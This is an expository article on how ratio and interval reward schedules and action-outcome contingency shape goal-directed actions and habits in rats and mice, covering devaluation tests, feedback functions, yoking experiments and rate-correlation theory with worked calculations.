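# How reward schedules and action-outcome contingency shape goal-directed behaviour and habits

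## Goal-directed actions, habits and the tests that tell them apart

Instrumental behaviour is behaviour that an animal or a person learns through its consequences, as when a rat learns to press a lever for food. Psychologists divide it into goal-directed actions and habits. A goal-directed action rests on a belief that the action causes a particular outcome (the specific reward it earns, such as a grain pellet) and on a current desire for that outcome. A habit is a response that the situation triggers, and it persists even when the animal no longer wants the outcome. Which one develops depends partly on how training links reward to action. Reward may depend on how many responses the animal makes or on how much time has passed, and it may also arrive after a delay or without any response.

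The usual subject is a hungry rat in a small chamber with a lever and a food tray. Pressing the lever delivers a food pellet, and after some sessions the rat presses steadily. It may press because it wants the pellet, or it may expect no pellet and press only because earlier pellets strengthened a tendency to press at the sight of the lever. The behaviour looks the same in both cases. To separate them, an experimenter has to change something that would matter only in the first case, and the obvious candidate is the value of the pellet.

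### The devaluation experiment

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that did not depend on pressing. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (free-operant means the rat can press whenever it likes), describe the foods as sugar pellets and grain pellets, either of which could be the earned food. The rats received the two foods on separate days in the first of two experiments, and in strict alternation within each session in the second.

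Next the experimenters removed the lever and gave each rat an aversion to one of the two foods. They let the rat eat the food, then induced stomach illness, and repeated this until the rat refused the food when it was freely available. The experimental group acquired an aversion to the food that pressing had earned, and the control group to the free food. The experimenters then returned the lever for an extinction test, in which the rats received no pellets of either kind, however much they pressed. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food.

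Illness might make a rat press less for reasons unrelated to the pellets, such as weakness or a wariness of all food. The control rats went through the same illness after eating an equally familiar food, so these general effects should reduce pressing in both groups. The groups differ in whether pressing had produced the food paired with illness.

It is just as important that the lever was absent during the illness phase. If the rats had pressed, eaten and fallen ill in one sequence, pressing itself could have become unpleasant, and even a rat that had not learned that pressing produced sugar pellets would have pressed less. Instead, the rats learned in one phase that pressing produced pellets and in another that the pellets made them ill. To press less at the test, they had to combine these two facts.

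Withholding the pellets at the test also ensures that the rat can't press less because it has just learned, press by press, that the lever now produces something nasty. Pressing fades in both groups when it no longer produces pellets, so the evidence has to come from comparing the groups, not from a fall from the training level. Adams and Dickinson ran reacquisition tests afterwards, which confirmed that the control group's aversion to the pellets was about as strong as the experimental group's. A weak aversion among the controls could otherwise have accounted for the whole difference in pressing.

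Later experimenters have kept the logic and refined the procedure. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* describes one current version, used with rats. It has five two-day cycles. On one day of each cycle, the rat gets 15 minutes with one food and then an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. On the other day, it gets the other food and a harmless injection of saline. The first cycle takes place in a separate room and the remaining four in the training chambers, with the levers retracted.

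Satiety is the other common method. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes rats that learn to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then eat their fill of one food before the test. This is quicker than inducing illness, but Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, warn that a full stomach may change the rat's situation enough to restore goal-directed control. Researchers looking for habits therefore mostly use taste aversion. Perez and Dickinson note that other groups have since found devaluation effects in monkeys and people.

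### Belief, desire and the stimulus-response link

The 1981 result shows that a rat can store information about which food its pressing earns. To count as goal-directed, the pressing must also meet two criteria that Dickinson and Pérez set out in the chapter *Actions and Habits* (2018). The desire criterion requires the behaviour to change when the value of the outcome changes. The belief criterion requires this change to come about through the relation between action and outcome.

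The belief criterion matters because plenty of behaviour seems aimed at food without resting on any belief about what the behaviour does. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that pecks at a small visual signal because the signal has regularly come before food. The experimenters then arranged that any peck cancelled the food. The bird pecked, lost its food and gradually stopped. Once it had stopped, the signal again came before food, and the pecking returned. Over 40 trials the bird went through this cycle twice. A bird acting on a belief about its pecks would have learned to hold back, but this one resumed pecking because holding back had restored the food. The pecking is a Pavlovian response, a reaction to a signal that predicts food.

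Pavlovian responses can also be sensitive to devaluation. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, rats given the drug MK-801 around a reminder session remained sensitive to the food's value but seemed less sensitive to the consequences of pressing. The paper raises the possibility that Pavlovian conditioning drove their remaining behaviour, since the rats' nose-pokes for food also varied with its value. Adams and Dickinson's free pellets help with this problem too, because their rats received both foods during training, so a general expectation of food in the chamber gives little reason for one group to press less than the other.

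The stimulus-response account of habit goes back to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that reward strengthens the association between a situation and the response that came before the reward. On this account, the outcome strengthens the association during training but is not part of what the animal learns. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) uses "reinforcement" for feedback from the outcome that strengthens a stimulus-response association, and "reward" for feedback that strengthens an action-outcome association. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) summarises the standard view that repetition builds the stimulus-response association, reward affects how fast it grows, and a strong enough association lets the stimulus trigger the response automatically.

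This account predicts that the two groups in the 1981 experiment would press equally, because a rat that has learned only a link between the lever and pressing has nothing in memory that a bad experience with sugar could alter. The groups did not press equally, so a pure stimulus-response theory of lever pressing fails, at least for rats trained in that way.

### Changing the contingency

Devaluation alters the desire and leaves the belief alone. The second standard test does the reverse. Contingency is the degree to which an action changes the chance of an outcome, and in its simplest form it is a difference between two probabilities:

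contingency = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action)

Suppose an experimenter divides a session into one-second slots, and a pellet arrives in 10% of the slots with a press. In the first case below, no pellets arrive in the slots without a press. In the second, free pellets arrive in 10% of them.

Earned pellets only: 0.10 − 0.00 = 0.10
With free pellets added: 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.00

In contingency degradation, a researcher adds free pellets so that a lever press is as likely to bring a pellet as before, but a rat that sits still does equally well. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reports that animals typically respond by performing the action less, though researchers disagree about why. Insensitivity to degradation and to devaluation both count as marks of habit. In principle, researchers should test for both, but according to Watson and colleagues,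 most studies in this tradition rely on devaluation alone.

### Schedules of reward

In the example, each press had a fixed chance of producing a pellet. This is one of several rules, or schedules, for rewarding a response. Tests in extinction require a schedule that rewards only some presses, because an animal used to a pellet for every press soon gives up when the pellets stop, leaving too few presses to compare.

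A ratio schedule gives a reward after a certain number of responses. On a fixed ratio, the number stays the same, as with a café card that earns a free coffee after every ten purchases. On a random ratio, each response has the same chance of reward whatever came before, as with a slot machine. Pulling the handle twice as fast brings twice as many wins an hour on average.

An interval schedule rewards the first response after a certain time has passed. Checking a mailbox is close to a fixed-interval schedule if the post comes at the same hour each day, because the first check after the delivery finds the letters and earlier checks do not make them come sooner. In a random-interval schedule, an outcome has a constant chance of becoming available in each second, and it then stays available until the next response. Checking a phone for messages works roughly like this. Ratio and interval schedules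 can also be "variable", which means that the required number of responses or amount of time varies around a set average.

Perez and Dickinson compare ratio and interval schedules to foraging. A ratio schedule resembles a food source that does not run down, so every attempt has the same chance of success. An interval schedule resembles nectar, which an animal drains in one visit and which then takes time to refill. Adams and Dickinson used a variable ratio schedule, which turned out to matter because pressing trained on interval schedules more readily persists after the reward is devalued.

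### Prediction error and two ways of choosing

Neither test explains how an animal acquires its beliefs or its habits. Many theories of learning begin with prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Let V be the value that an animal expects from pressing, R the reward it gets and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. After each press,

new V = old V + α(R − old V)

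If α is 0.1, the reward is worth 1 and V starts at 0, the first reward raises V to 0.10, the second to 0.19 and the third to 0.271. The increases shrink as the reward becomes less surprising. Yamada and Toda (2023), in *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network*, use the fuller version common in machine learning, in which the error also includes the best value available after the next step, discounted because it lies in the future.

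Model-free learning stores a value for each action and picks actions by those values. Model-based learning, as *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* defines it, builds a predictive model of the specific consequences of actions and works through that model to evaluate the options. This takes time and computation, but it means a change in one part of the world can immediately alter a choice elsewhere, before the animal has experienced the new result of that choice.

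The two learners respond differently to devaluation. Suppose the stored value of pressing is 0.9 after training. A model-free rat cannot press while the lever is away, so it experiences no prediction error about pressing, and the stored value is still 0.9 when the lever returns. During the test, each unrewarded press lowers that value by a tenth, to 0.81 and then 0.73, whichever food the experimenter has devalued, so the groups do not differ. A model-based rat predicts that pressing will produce sugar, which is now worthless to it, so it has reason to stop before the first press. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* explains that this is why computational researchers treat model-based and model-free algorithms as formal versions of goal-directed and habitual control.

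Model-free learning only partly matches habit. A model-free learner ranks actions by how much reward they have brought, regardless of which outcome it is working for, whereas a stimulus-response link contains no estimate of an action's value. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* that model-free learning may help to form a habit but has little in common with the habit once it exists. They also object that the sequential decision task researchers mostly use to measure model-free choice has constantly drifting reward probabilities, while habits are thought to need stable conditions.

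Kevin Miller and co-workers proposed that habits grow from repetition alone, and they assigned both model-based and model-free computations to goal-directed control. If so, an unrewarded press would slightly strengthen a habit even though it lowers the action's model-free value. When Watson and colleagues reviewed the idea, they found no direct experimental support for it, but Nebe and colleagues later provided some. They varied how often people chose an option separately from how much reward it gave, and in a second task they removed external reward. More frequent choice during training led to stronger habits at test.

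They also compared six laboratory measures of habit, including devaluation, contingency degradation and model-free choice, and found no evidence that these overlapped. This is a strong reason not to use the terms interchangeably, at least in human research. However, some contributors to the collection that Melnikoff and colleagues introduce argue that model-free learning has many features of habit and contributes to behaviour that people usually call habitual.

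### Inferring a habit from an absent effect

A drop in pressing after devaluation is evidence that the rat knew what the lever produced. When pressing does not drop, researchers usually infer a habit, but this inference is much weaker. Watson and colleagues list other reasons why an animal might press equally for a wanted and an unwanted food: it may be confused, it may not yet have learned which response earns which food, or it may be exploring because the pellets have stopped. The experimenter may also have failed to change how much the animal values the food. Heyes and Dickinson describe rats shifted from hunger to thirst, which ought to change how much they want sugar solution, but the shift affects their actions only if they have previously consumed both the solution and the food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter unaware of this would find no change and wrongly conclude that the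 rats had no goal.

Many animal experiments also use too few subjects to detect a moderate difference reliably, and in these tests a missed difference looks the same as a habit. The gap between the groups is often widest in the first minutes, before extinction reduces responding in both, so averaging over a long session makes a researcher more likely to find "habit" than looking only at the beginning. Watson and colleagues recommend showing both groups' response curves over time.

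Evidence from the brain gives stronger grounds than the behavioural test alone for interpreting insensitivity to devaluation as habit. When rats lose the function of the dorsomedial striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, their responding becomes insensitive to devaluation. Loss of function in the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum has the opposite effect and makes habitual responding goal-directed again. The earlier insensitivity of this second group is unlikely to reflect ignorance of what the lever delivered, because brain damage could hardly have supplied that knowledge.

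Even so, a single goal-seeking system can fail the devaluation test without any stimulus-response link. Yamada and Toda simulated an agent that moves between many responses, such as grooming, exploring and pressing a lever. It chose each destination for its reward and always took the shortest available path. After pressing had been rewarded enough, most paths ran through it. When the value of the food then went to zero, the agent kept pressing on its way to other responses. The simulation cannot show that rats work like this.

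The test can also lead experimenters to classify behaviour as either goal-directed or habitual when it may be a mixture of both. In *Actions and Habits*, Dickinson and Pérez propose that the two systems' contributions to a response add together. In a hypothetical example, if a rat presses ten times a minute, seven from desire for the pellet and three from habit, complete devaluation leaves three presses a minute. The experimenter sees a clear effect and calls the rat goal-directed, missing the habit. Alternatively, each press may be entirely goal-directed or entirely habitual, with the animal switching between the two during the test.

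Group averages can hide a mixture of individuals in the same way. Watson and colleagues cite a human study by Eva Pool and others in which about a third of the participants responded more for the food they still wanted than for the devalued one, while the rest responded about equally for both. The average still showed a significant devaluation effect, so researchers using the usual analysis would have classed the whole sample as goal-directed. A single animal can also use both kinds of control. Mice have learned to press the same lever for the same pellets in a goal-directed way in a setting where they were trained on a ratio schedule, and habitually in a setting where they were trained on an interval schedule.

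## Ratio and interval schedules and their effect on outcome devaluation

Before Adams and Dickinson's 1981 study, experiments in 1974, 1975 and 1980 had also made a food unwanted and then tested whether rats would still press for it. None found that devaluation reduced pressing. Perez and Dickinson point out that the rats in these earlier experiments had all learned on variable-interval schedules, whereas those in the 1981 study had learned on a variable-ratio schedule. The schedule could therefore explain the different results. But experiments from different years differ in many other ways, and changing the schedule also changes how fast rats press and how much food they earn, so a direct comparison was needed to settle the matter.

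### Rewards for pausing

On a random-interval schedule, a press collects any pellet that has become available, so immediately afterwards there is nothing to collect. If the rat now pauses for t seconds before pressing again, the chance that this next press produces a pellet is

P(reward) = 1 − exp(−t/T)

where T is the average interval in seconds. The term exp(−t/T) is the chance that t seconds pass without a pellet becoming available. With an average interval of one minute, a press after a 3-second pause has a 4.9% chance of reward. After 6 seconds the chance is 9.5%, after 30 seconds 39%, and after a full minute 63%. On a random-ratio schedule that rewards one press in 20 on average, the chance is 5% however long the rat has waited.

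The formula treats time as continuous, but laboratory computers usually work in steps. *Orbital Frontal Cortex Projections to Secondary Motor Cortex Mediate Exploitation* (Schreiner and Gremel, 2018) describes a one-minute schedule in which the program has a 10% chance of making a reward available every 6 seconds. After ten steps, the chance that a reward is waiting is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, close to the 63% from the formula.

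Interval schedules therefore reward a larger share of the presses that follow long pauses. If reward strengthens whatever the animal has just done, it will strengthen waiting before pressing, and the animal will press more slowly. Ratio schedules have no such bias. They may even favour short pauses when an animal presses in bursts, as Perez and Dickinson acknowledge, because most of its presses, and so most of its rewards, fall inside a burst.

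On an interval schedule, waiting longer between presses increases the food earned per press but not the total. On the one-minute schedule, a rat that presses once a minute earns 0.63 pellets a minute, about two-thirds of the 0.95 earned by a rat that presses ten times as often, every 6 seconds.

### Feedback functions

A feedback function gives the reward rate that an animal will obtain at each response rate. For a ratio schedule, it is a straight line:

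Y = nB

Here B is the number of responses per minute, Y is the number of rewards per minute, and n is the chance that a response earns a reward, which is 1/20 for a ratio of 20.

For an interval schedule, suppose that the rat presses at random moments. A pellet takes T minutes on average to become available. It then waits for the next press, which comes after 1/B minutes on average. The average time from one reward to the next is the sum of these, T + 1/B, so the reward rate is

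Y = 1/(T + 1/B) = B/(1 + TB)

The rate cannot exceed 1/T, because the rat cannot collect pellets faster than they become available. The table compares an interval schedule averaging one minute with a ratio schedule averaging 20 presses.

| Presses per minute | Rewards per minute, 1-minute interval | Rewards per minute, ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
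| 20 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 2.00 |

On the interval schedule, a rat that speeds up from 10 to 20 presses a minute raises its reward rate only from 0.91 to 0.95 pellets a minute, a change it would hardly notice. On the ratio schedule, the same increase in pressing doubles its reward rate from 0.5 to 1.0 pellets a minute.

The interval curve does rise at low press rates, though. Going from 1 press a minute to 5 adds a third of a pellet a minute on the interval schedule and only a fifth on the ratio schedule. With these settings, an extra press earns more on the interval schedule as long as the rat presses less than about 3.5 times a minute. Both the schedule and the animal's own pace therefore determine how strongly food depends on pressing, and a slow animal on an interval schedule may experience a fairly close connection between the two.

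Researchers still dispute the exact form of the interval curve. Perez and Dickinson use a version with an extra parameter, Y = B/(TB + a), where a depends on the conditions of the experiment and on the animal's pattern of responding. With a equal to 1, this is the formula above, which William Baum published in another form in 1981. A rival formula from Drazen Prelec is

Y = B(1 − exp(−1/(TB)))

The pause formula gives this for a rat that spaces its presses evenly, since each pause then lasts 1/B minutes. The income is 0.95 pellets a minute at 10 presses a minute and 0.98 at 20, slightly more than Baum's formula gives, because a rat that presses evenly wastes fewer presses by making them in quick succession.

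Silveira, Siqueira and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling VI and VDRL feedback functions*, compared four candidate formulas by computer simulation. Animal experiments are poorly suited to this because an experimenter cannot hold an animal's response rate at a chosen value. The simulated subject had a fixed chance of responding at each instant, and the program ran 500 one-hour sessions at every rate from 0 to 200 responses a minute. Baum's formula fitted best for all six intervals, from 5 to 60 seconds. At 60 seconds, it accounted for 99% of the variation in reward rate, compared with 86% for Prelec's formula, 83% for Peter Killeen's and 59% for Howard Rachlin's.

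This result was expected because Baum's formula is derived from random responding, and the program responded at random. Silveira and colleagues also simulated responding in bursts and found the same curve. But an animal that leaves the lever for several minutes must earn fewer pellets than one that spreads out the same number of presses, because only one pellet is waiting when it returns. The best formula for a real animal therefore depends on how it distributes its presses over time. The choice of formula makes little difference to the contrast with ratio schedules, because each of these curves becomes much flatter at high response rates.

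### The yoking experiment of 1983

A simple comparison of ratio-trained and interval-trained rats would be hard to interpret. Rats press faster on ratio schedules, so they may earn more pellets per minute, and the chance that a press earns a pellet will usually differ too. Either difference could affect what the rats learn about the lever. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams dealt with this in 1983 by yoking, in which the behaviour of one subject, the master, sets the reward rate or reward probability for another. Perez and Dickinson describe two yoking arrangements.

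In the first, the masters trained on an interval schedule. Each press by a yoked rat had the same chance of reward as the masters' presses, which put the yoked rats on a ratio schedule. Suppose a master presses 10 times a minute on a one-minute interval and earns 0.91 pellets a minute. About one press in 11 succeeds, so the yoked rat works on a ratio of 11. If the yoked rat presses 20 times a minute, it earns 1.8 pellets a minute, twice as many as its master, although each press is equally likely to be rewarded for both rats.

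After training, the experimenters devalued the food and measured pressing again. Devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio group but did not change it in the interval group, even though the probability of reward had been the same for both groups.

Ratio-trained rats that press faster at the same reward probability earn food more often, and they may have learned more about it for that reason. In the other arrangement, the experimenters addressed this possibility by making the ratio-trained rats the masters and matching the reward rate of the interval-trained rats to theirs. Devaluation again reduced pressing after ratio training but had no effect after interval training.

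This second result counts more strongly against the idea that goal-directed control depends on how reliably a press brings food. The interval rats pressed more slowly than the ratio rats for the same number of pellets, so each of their presses was more likely to succeed. Suppose a ratio rat presses 20 times a minute and earns one pellet, a 5% chance per press. The interval rat yoked to it earns one pellet a minute from only 10 presses, a 10% chance per press. If a higher chance of reward strengthened a rat's belief that pressing produces food, the interval rats should have been more sensitive to devaluation, but they were the ones that pressed regardless of it.

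Perez and Dickinson argue that these findings count against two families of theory. In associative theories, the probability of reward determines the strength of the link between a response and its outcome. In reinforcement-learning theories, the same probability enters the calculation of an action's value. Both therefore predict equal goal-directed control in the first arrangement and, other things being equal, greater control for the interval rats in the second. Perez and Dickinson propose instead that the decisive factor is how closely changes in a rat's response rate correlate with changes in its reward rate.

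The 1983 experiment alone does not establish that proposal. Reward rate is response rate multiplied by the probability of reward per response, so yoking cannot match both reward rate and reward probability between groups that respond at different rates. In the arrangement that matched reward rate, the ratio rats pressed faster and so had more practice at pressing for each pellet earned. A theory in which practice builds habits would predict more habit in the ratio group, so practice is an unlikely explanation, but response rate could matter in some other way.

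Yoking also left in place the interval schedule's extra reward for long pauses, and some experimenters have asked whether this makes responding habitual. Perez and Dickinson think it does not, because interval schedules also reward pauses when rats learn to choose between two levers, yet those rats remain goal-directed.

The ratio-trained rats may also have pressed partly from habit, because a devaluation effect does not rule out a mixture of habitual and goal-directed behaviour. The experiment shows only that more of the behaviour depended on the food's current value after ratio training than after interval training.

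### Separate groups of mice

Perez and Dickinson cite three sets of mouse experiments as replications. All the mouse studies described below devalued food by satiety. Since a full stomach may restore goal-directed control, this method should, if anything, make habits harder to find after interval training.

Wiltgen, Sinclair and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice*, trained 12 mice on ratio schedules and 11 on interval schedules. Every mouse had two sessions a day, one with a lever that produced grain pellets and one with a lever that produced chocolate pellets. For the first six days, each press produced a pellet. Over the next 14 days, the ratio group moved from an average of 5 presses per pellet to 10 and then 20, while the interval group moved from an average interval of 15 seconds to 30 and then 60. The mice spent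 the last ten days on the final schedules.

The mice then ate one kind of pellet freely for an hour, followed by ten minutes with both levers but no pellets. Ratio-trained mice pressed less on the lever that had produced the food they had just eaten (F = 8.3, p < 0.05; F compares a difference with the variation among animals). Interval-trained mice showed no statistically significant difference between the levers (F = 2.2). Each analysis included 11 mice because one ratio mouse had not eaten before the test.

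The two groups had pressed at similar rates during training, so this experiment addresses the difference in response rate that yoking had left. Its statistical evidence is weaker, because a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other do not establish a difference between the groups, and Wiltgen and colleagues report no direct test of that difference for devaluation. They did find that the interval group pressed more than the ratio group when they played sounds that the mice had learned to associate with food, which they interpret as a greater influence of reward cues on habits.

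In a more direct statistical comparison, Schreiner and Gremel trained separate groups of mice to press a single lever, ending with a ratio schedule of 20 or an interval schedule of 60 seconds. Before one test, the mice ate their fill of the food they had earned by pressing. Before the other, they ate a food they knew from their home cage, to control for the general effects of a full stomach. Devaluation reduced pressing in ratio mice (p = 0.01) but not reliably in interval mice (p = 0.23).

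The test also included a new lever, and devaluation did not affect pressing on it in either group. A combined analysis of 11 mice showed that the schedule altered how devaluation affected the two levers (p = 0.004). However, the ratio mice had pressed faster during training. Schreiner and Gremel found no significant relationship between an animal's response rate and the size of its devaluation effect, but response rate late in training accounted for a quarter of the variation in that effect, which is too much to dismiss with so few mice.

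In *Different dorsal striatum circuits mediate action discrimination and action generalization*, another of the three works that Perez and Dickinson cite, Hilario, Holloway and colleagues trained mice on schedules known to favour either habits or goal-directed actions. They were mainly interested in how far the learned response carried over to a new lever. This carry-over may accompany habit, but it is a different measure from devaluation, and Schreiner and Gremel's results are a reason not to treat the two as equivalent.

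### Both schedules in one mouse

Comparing each mouse with itself removes differences between mice in how quickly they learn and how hard they work for food. Gremel and Costa (2013), in *Orbitofrontal and striatal circuits dynamically encode the shift*, introduced a procedure in which a mouse learns to press in two settings, under a ratio schedule in one and an interval schedule in the other. They used it again in *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions* (2013) to study the effects of brain damage.

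In the premotor study, each mouse worked every day in two chambers, one with striped walls and one with clear walls. In both chambers, the lever was in the same position and delivered the same food. After some days when every press produced food, the mice spent two days on a ratio of 10 in one chamber and an interval of 30 seconds in the other, then four days on a ratio of 20 and an interval of 60 seconds. A session ended after 15 rewards or an hour, whichever came first. This limited the number of rewards in each chamber but did not match how quickly the mice earned them.

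Six control mice had undergone surgery without brain damage. In the ratio chamber, they pressed less after eating their fill of the food they earned by pressing than after eating another food, but in the interval chamber they pressed about equally after either food. Because the same mice showed both patterns within a single day, an overall difference in appetite or in sensitivity to satiety cannot explain the result. However, the evidence that devaluation had different effects in the two chambers is borderline. Gremel and Costa report p = 0.05, but their F value of 3.95 corresponds to a probability nearer 0.06.

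The researchers also trained separate control groups of seven mice on one schedule each. Devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio group. For the interval schedule, they found that premotor damage did not change the effect of devaluation, but this is not a direct comparison of the two schedules. After ratio training, the damage abolished the devaluation effect in both versions of the experiment. Mice with the damage still pressed at normal rates in training, so they could perform the action and seem to have lost only its dependence on the value of the food.

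Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018), in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, instead kept the setting constant and gave each mouse two levers. One lever always worked on a ratio schedule and the other on an interval schedule, and each was available alone for 15 minutes a day. They chose a final ratio of 8 and an interval of 60 seconds so that eight mice implanted with recording electrodes would press and earn sugar solution at similar rates on both levers.

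The feedback functions show how this is possible. A mouse that presses 7 times a minute earns 0.875 rewards a minute on either schedule, since 7/8 and 7/(1 + 7) are equal. With a ratio of 20, it would have to press 19 times a minute to earn the same on both schedules. When response rate and reward rate are both equal, the chance of reward per press is equal too, so Barker and colleagues matched all three averages, while the two yoking arrangements could match only some of them. The schedules still differ in how reward rate changes with press rate. At 14 presses a minute, the ratio lever would yield 1.75 rewards a minute and the interval lever 0.93.

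After the mice drank sugar solution for an hour, they pressed less on the ratio lever than on the interval lever, relative to their normal pressing on each. They also pressed less on the ratio lever when the solution arrived regardless of their presses. This experiment has the best-matched training of the mouse studies, but its devaluation test is one of the weaker ones because it had no comparison day on which the mice filled up on a different food. Barker and colleagues concede that general satiety may have caused the effect, and that responding on the two levers may fade at different speeds once rewards stop.

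### Interval training without a ratio group

A more recent mouse study, *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026), varied the amount of training but not the type of schedule. The researchers held the animals' heads still, which makes it possible to follow individual brain cells under a microscope. The mice first earned a flavoured drink with every press. All 27 then spent one day on a variable interval of 15 seconds, followed by either two or seven days on a variable interval of 30 seconds. None trained on a ratio schedule that required more than one press, so the experiment does not test the difference between ratio and interval schedules.

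After two days on the 30-second schedule, mice pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned than after filling up on another flavour (p < 0.0001). After seven days, there was no reliable difference (p = 0.63), and a direct comparison confirmed that the amount of training changed the effect of devaluation. Interval schedules therefore do not make pressing habitual from the start. Gremel and Costa tested their mice after six days on interval schedules, and Wiltgen and colleagues tested theirs after 14, so neither study shows how the interval-trained mice would have behaved earlier.

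The head-fixed mice may also have pressed slowly enough for their pace to strongly affect how many rewards they earned. Manusky and colleagues rationed the animals' water according to how often they pressed, on a scale that stopped at 100 presses in an hour-long session. If presses come at random times, Baum's formula gives about 35 rewards for 50 presses an hour on a 30-second interval, and about 55 rewards for 100 presses. A mouse in this range could earn over 50% more rewards by pressing twice as often, whereas a rat that goes from 10 to 20 presses a minute on a one-minute interval earns less than 5% more.

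## Rate-correlation theory

Rate-correlation theory holds that an animal comes to believe that pressing produces pellets to the extent that, in its recent experience, more pressing has gone with more pellets. The theory starts from the animal's experience rather than the feedback function, which describes the schedule as the experimenter sees it. A rat has only its own recent presses and pellets to go on, so if it always presses at the same rate, it never finds out what another rate would earn.

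### From Baum's law of effect to Dickinson's theory

Thorndike's law of effect depends on contiguity, the closeness in time between a response and its outcome. In 1973, William Baum proposed a law of effect based on correlation instead. His abstract, reprinted in Behaviorist Book Club's *The correlation-based law of effect*, describes the animal and its environment as a feedback system in which behaviour and the food supply affect each other. Baum therefore expected orderly relations in totals over time rather than in single events. According to Perez and Dickinson, he divided a session into successive time samples and plotted the number of responses in each sample against the number of outcomes. If the points rise from left to right, responses and outcomes are correlated.

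Baum's law described behaviour and did not require the animal to know about the correlation. He has since moved further from the traditional law of effect. *Rethinking Reinforcement* (Baum, 2012) calls the concept of reinforcement "at least incomplete and almost certainly incorrect" and builds on allocation, induction and correlation instead. Allocation is how an animal divides its time among activities, and induction is how events such as food prompt particular activities. A later article, *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules*, gives each activity a competitive weight, which depends on variables such as the rate, amount and immediacy of food. An activity's share of the animal's time equals its share of the total weight. If pressing has a weight of 3 and a rat's other activities have a combined weight of 1, the rat presses for three-quarters of the time. Such equations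 can describe how fast animals respond on different schedules, but they do not distinguish a rat that wants the pellet from one that presses out of habit.

In 1985, Anthony Dickinson applied Baum's correlation to goal-directed action and habit. He argued that the rate correlation an animal experiences determines how strongly it learns that the response produces the outcome. In his account, a high correlation produces a strong belief and therefore goal-directed action, while under a low correlation the response is habitual. This would explain the results of the 1983 yoking experiment.

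To turn this proposal into a working model, Dickinson and Omar Pérez had to specify what an animal remembers and how it uses the memory. In *Mathematical Principles of Reinforcement*, Killeen had already based a theory on the correlation between behaviour and incentives in short-term memory. The chapter *Actions and Habits* reported simulations of a two-system theory in which beliefs depend on rate correlation. Pérez and Dickinson published the full model in *A theory of actions and habits* (2020).

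### How the model computes the correlation

The goal-directed part of the model works as follows.

1. The simulated animal divides time into samples of 20 seconds and counts its responses and outcomes in each.
2. It keeps the counts from the 20 most recent samples in memory. Together they cover 400 seconds, or just under seven minutes.
3. Whenever a sample ends, its counts enter the memory and those of the oldest sample drop out.
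4. If the memory contains at least one outcome, the animal computes the correlation between the response counts and the outcome counts.
5. It averages this correlation with earlier values to obtain the current goal-directed strength, g. If the memory contains no outcomes, g stays as it was.

The correlation in step 4 is the ordinary Pearson coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Let b be the number of responses in a sample and y the number of outcomes, with a bar for the average across the memory. Then

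r = Σ(b − b̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(b − b̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

A memory of four samples is enough to show the calculation. In both cases below, the animal makes 4, 8, 12 and 16 responses, so only the outcomes differ.

| Sample | Responses | Outcomes rise with responses | Outcomes barely change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 0.26 |

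When outcomes rise with responses, every four extra responses bring one more outcome, so the correlation is perfect. When outcomes barely change, the responses differ from their average of 10 by −6, −2, 2 and 6, and the outcomes differ from their average of 1.25 by −0.25, −0.25, 0.75 and −0.25. Multiplying each response difference by the matching outcome difference and adding the products gives 1.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 2. The squared differences add up to 80 for responses and 0.75 for outcomes, so r = 2/√(80 × 0.75) = 2/√60, or about 0.26.

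Suppose a fifth sample in the second case has 10 responses and one outcome. The first sample drops out, so the memory holds 8, 12, 16 and 10 responses with 1, 2, 1 and 1 outcomes, and the correlation falls to 0.10. A four-sample memory is very sensitive to chance, which is a good reason to use a longer one and average the results.

The coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, regardless of its slope. An animal that earned exactly one pellet for every 40 responses would also have a correlation of 1, although each response would earn a tenth as much as in the table. The flat feedback function of an interval schedule therefore lowers the correlation only because chance also affects how many pellets arrive. When faster pressing adds very few pellets, chance variation between samples hides its effect.

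### Why ratio schedules give a higher correlation

Luck also matters on a ratio schedule, so even there the correlation is far from 1. Let p be the chance that a press earns a pellet, m the average number of presses in a sample and v their variance, a measure of how much the number of presses differs from sample to sample. The presses contribute p²v to the variance in pellets, and luck contributes p(1 − p)m. The long-run correlation is the square root of the share that presses contribute:

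r = √[pv / (pv + (1 − p)m)]

If the rat presses at random moments, the variance equals the average, and the formula reduces to r = √p. A random ratio of 20 gives a correlation of 0.22, and a random ratio of 5 gives 0.45. Pressing faster does not change either correlation.

An interval schedule adds a further complication, because each press takes any pellet that is waiting and leaves less for the presses that follow. Let B again be the press rate, T the average interval, Y the reward rate from Baum's formula and L the length of a sample. With k = B + 1/T and D = L/k − (1 − exp(−kL))/k², random pressing gives

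r = Y(L − BD) / √[BL × Y(L − 2YD)]

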